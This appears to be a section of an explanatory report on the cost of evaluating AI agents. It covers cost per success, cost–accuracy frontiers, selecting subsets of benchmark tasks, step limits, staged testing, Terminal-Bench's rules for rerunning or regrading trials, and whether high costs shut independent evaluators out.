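### Cost per success and the cost–accuracy frontier

Cost per success is the total cost of all trials divided by the number that succeeded. It keeps a cheap agent that usually fails from looking like a bargain. But it leaves out the cost of dealing with failures afterward, which can change which agent to choose. Suppose a shop is choosing between four refund agents, and an employee has to handle each failed case, at $5 per case.

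| Agent | Cost per trial | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per customer, with failures handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.05 | 50% | $0.10 | $2.55 |
| B | $0.10 | 60% | $0.17 | $2.10 |
| C | $0.15 | 90% | $0.17 | $0.65 |
| D | $0.40 | 88% | $0.45 | $1.00 |

Agent A has the lowest cost per success but costs the shop the most overall. This calculation assumes the shop notices every failure. An agent that wrongly tells customers they have their money could cost more than $5 each time.

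The cost–accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, is the set of agents with the highest success rate for their price. Agent D is not on it, because C costs less and succeeds more often. Agent B isn't on it either, although no single agent beats it on both measures. If the shop sent half its customers to A and half to C, it would pay the same $0.10 per trial as with B and succeed more often, 70% of the time.

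Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) why accuracy alone can mislead. On HumanEval, they had a model retry each programming problem up to five times until its code passed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time. This simple method was about as accurate as the best elaborate agents they tested, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. The models are now old, but a developer can still raise a score by paying for more attempts without improving the agent's design.

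On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a typical benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the frontier for only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced dollar cost with token count, it was on the frontier for three. A price change can move the frontier, which is another reason to publish token counts alongside dollar costs.

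### Running fewer tasks

The simplest way to cut the cost of a large benchmark is to run only some of its tasks. Ndzomga recommends tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents passed. A task that all agents pass or all fail doesn't show which agent is better, and the information from a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), is greatest when the chance of success *p* is 50%.

This filter removed 44–70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks. The Hugging Face article reports a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. Agents ranked in largely the same order on the smaller sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 and a low of 0.87.

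Evaluators can shrink non-agent benchmarks much further than agent benchmarks. According to the article, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Such tests often have thousands of short questions, many of them redundant. Agent benchmarks usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so evaluators can remove fewer, and each remaining task still needs a full run.

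The filter has three main drawbacks. It needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents. It also fails when few tasks have medium difficulty, as in SciCode, where only 4 of 65 qualified. Most importantly, it preserves rankings but not scores, because the selected tasks do not represent the whole benchmark.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) measured that last problem by comparing 14 ways of choosing tasks, plus a version of Ndzomga's filter, using published results from ten benchmarks. The table shows how four of the methods performed with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where all 500 tasks cost about $225. The figures are medians over 13 agents, except the last column, which divides cost by failures found.

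| Method of choosing tasks | Cost | Error in estimated score | Failures found | Cost per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $45 | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $1.64 |
| Spread across categories | $47 | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $1.62 |
| Middling difficulty | $63 | 12.6 points | 39.8 | $1.58 |
| Hardest, as rated by a language model | $80 | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $1.51 |

The second method groups tasks by features such as the software project and the length of the description, then takes one from each group in turn. It had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks. But on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. A team without old results to check the method against would be safer choosing tasks at random.

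Tasks of medium difficulty also cost more than average, making up 20% of the tasks in this test but 28% of the cost. Ndzomga assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks, so the estimated dollar savings are probably too high.

Asgari and colleagues recommend using the hardest tasks to find failures early. These tasks revealed nearly twice as many failures as a random sample but also cost nearly twice as much to run, so the cost per failure barely changed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, random selection cost less per failure. Choosing hard tasks makes more sense when time for reading transcripts is scarce, because more of the transcripts will contain a failure.

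More elaborate ways of selecting tasks may do little to improve accuracy. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, used 32 OSWorld tasks to predict agents' scores on the full OSWorld benchmark. The selection method it chose had an average error of 4.4 points, compared with 5.1 for random selection balanced by difficulty. A third method, which estimated each agent's ability with a statistical model from school testing, had an error of 8.1 points.

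All these methods fix the list of tasks before the agent starts. An adaptive test chooses each task based on the agent's earlier results, as some computerised exams do. Such tests usually rely on the kind of ability model that did worst in *cua-speedrun*, which had only eight agents to fit it. Adaptive testing is therefore more promising for a public benchmark with a hundred past agents than for a team that has only three.

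Removing tasks from a team's own 50-task suite would usually lose more precision than the savings are worth. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty would be especially harmful in a regression suite, because the agent should pass nearly all the tasks and the filter would delete almost all of them.

### Stopping early, cheaper graders and staged tests

Failed trials can be expensive because agents often keep going until they reach a limit. In the Sonnet 4.6 example, the input for a 60-step trial costs $1.68, nearly three times as much as for a 30-step trial. Suppose 80 of 100 trials finish in 30 steps and the other 20 would take 60. Stopping every trial at step 30 saves 27% of the input cost. If two of the long trials would have passed, stopping them early also lowers the score by two percentage points.

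A step limit can change a ranking too, because it penalises agents that succeed slowly. A team can choose a limit by checking its saved transcripts to see how many steps successful trials took. Several failures in a row may come from faulty tasks, like those Buchanan and colleagues repaired, rather than from a stuck agent.

Stopping the whole evaluation early is safer when the team only needs a yes-or-no decision. If a release requires at least 45 passes on 50 tasks, the team can stop at the sixth failure because the agent can no longer qualify. An agent that passes 60% of the time would typically reach that point after about 15 tasks, saving around 70% of the running cost. However, the team doesn't get an accurate score or a full list of failures.

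A cheaper grader saves much only if grading is a large part of the total cost. Replacing o1 with o3-mini cut PaperBench's grading cost by more than 90%. In the 50-task example, halving the price of the judges would save $32 out of $738, and a less accurate judge could easily cost more than that in extra expert labels.

Staged testing gives every candidate a cheap test and only the best ones an expensive test. Suppose the team has ten versions of its agent. Four trials per task for each version would cost $2,380, not counting human review. One trial per task for all ten, then three more for the top three, would cost about $1,130. The risk is that the best version scores badly in the first round by chance and is eliminated. Luck also inflates the finalists' first-round scores, so the later trials give a fairer estimate.

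### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Terminal-Bench uses a three-part version number, such as 4.0.0, to decide when to rerun or regrade old trials. The last column gives the cost of each case for the 200 trials in the example.

| Part that increases | Typical changes | Old results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, prompts, tools, data or the agent's resources | Rerun | $238 |
| Second | The grader | Regrade | $64 |
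| Third | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution or a newly fixed software version | Reuse | None |

Even removing a task counts as a change to the first part. Two of the tasks the maintainers dropped from version 4.0 were "saturated", meaning every model in the latest generation solved them in all five trials.

Pinning a software version does not always belong in the third row. If old trials used a different version, the agent may have faced a different task, and reusing those results would be wrong. For a private suite, a team can also rerun only the tasks that changed. Repeating ten of the 50 would cost $48.

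Sharing logs also lets other people reuse results. Asgari et al. and Ndzomga studied task selection without running any agents, because benchmark maintainers had published every agent's result on every task. The Hugging Face article promotes a common format for such records, called Every Eval Ever. It claims, without a supporting calculation, that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined.

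Evaluators can't answer every question from old logs, which show only how an agent behaved with a particular harness and model. Providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, as Kapoor and colleagues found the hosting company Together AI had done with DeepSeek R1. Public transcripts may also reveal solutions to later agents, so evaluators may need to withhold some of them.

### Whether cost keeps independent evaluators out

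The Hugging Face article argues that money, more than technical skill, now limits the evaluations that universities, government safety institutes and journalists can run. By its estimate, testing six models on PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000, and running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with eight repeats would cost about $320,000. If only AI companies can afford reliable results, they end up evaluating their own products.

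These totals come from multiplying published costs and don't account for prompt caching or smaller sets of tasks, so a careful evaluator could pay less. The leaderboard offers more direct evidence, as a well-funded university project left out Opus 4.1 runs and repeat runs because of their price. The article gives no count of evaluators who have given up for this reason.

One reply is that prices fall quickly. OpenAI's o3 cost 80% less by September 2025 than at its release, so calls that had cost $10,000 would have cost $2,000. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens then, while Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model released about a year later, costs $8. A university that can wait will be able to repeat today's evaluations cheaply.

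But independent evaluators often need to test the newest models before or soon after release, and those models attempt longer tasks. On six of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, higher accuracy was associated with higher token use. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of writing tasks and reading transcripts. Falling token prices therefore help most with older models and short product tests, and much less with independent checks of the most advanced systems.

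Outside funding can pay for those checks, but it may come from the companies being evaluated. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs, and the leaderboard ranks models from some of these companies.
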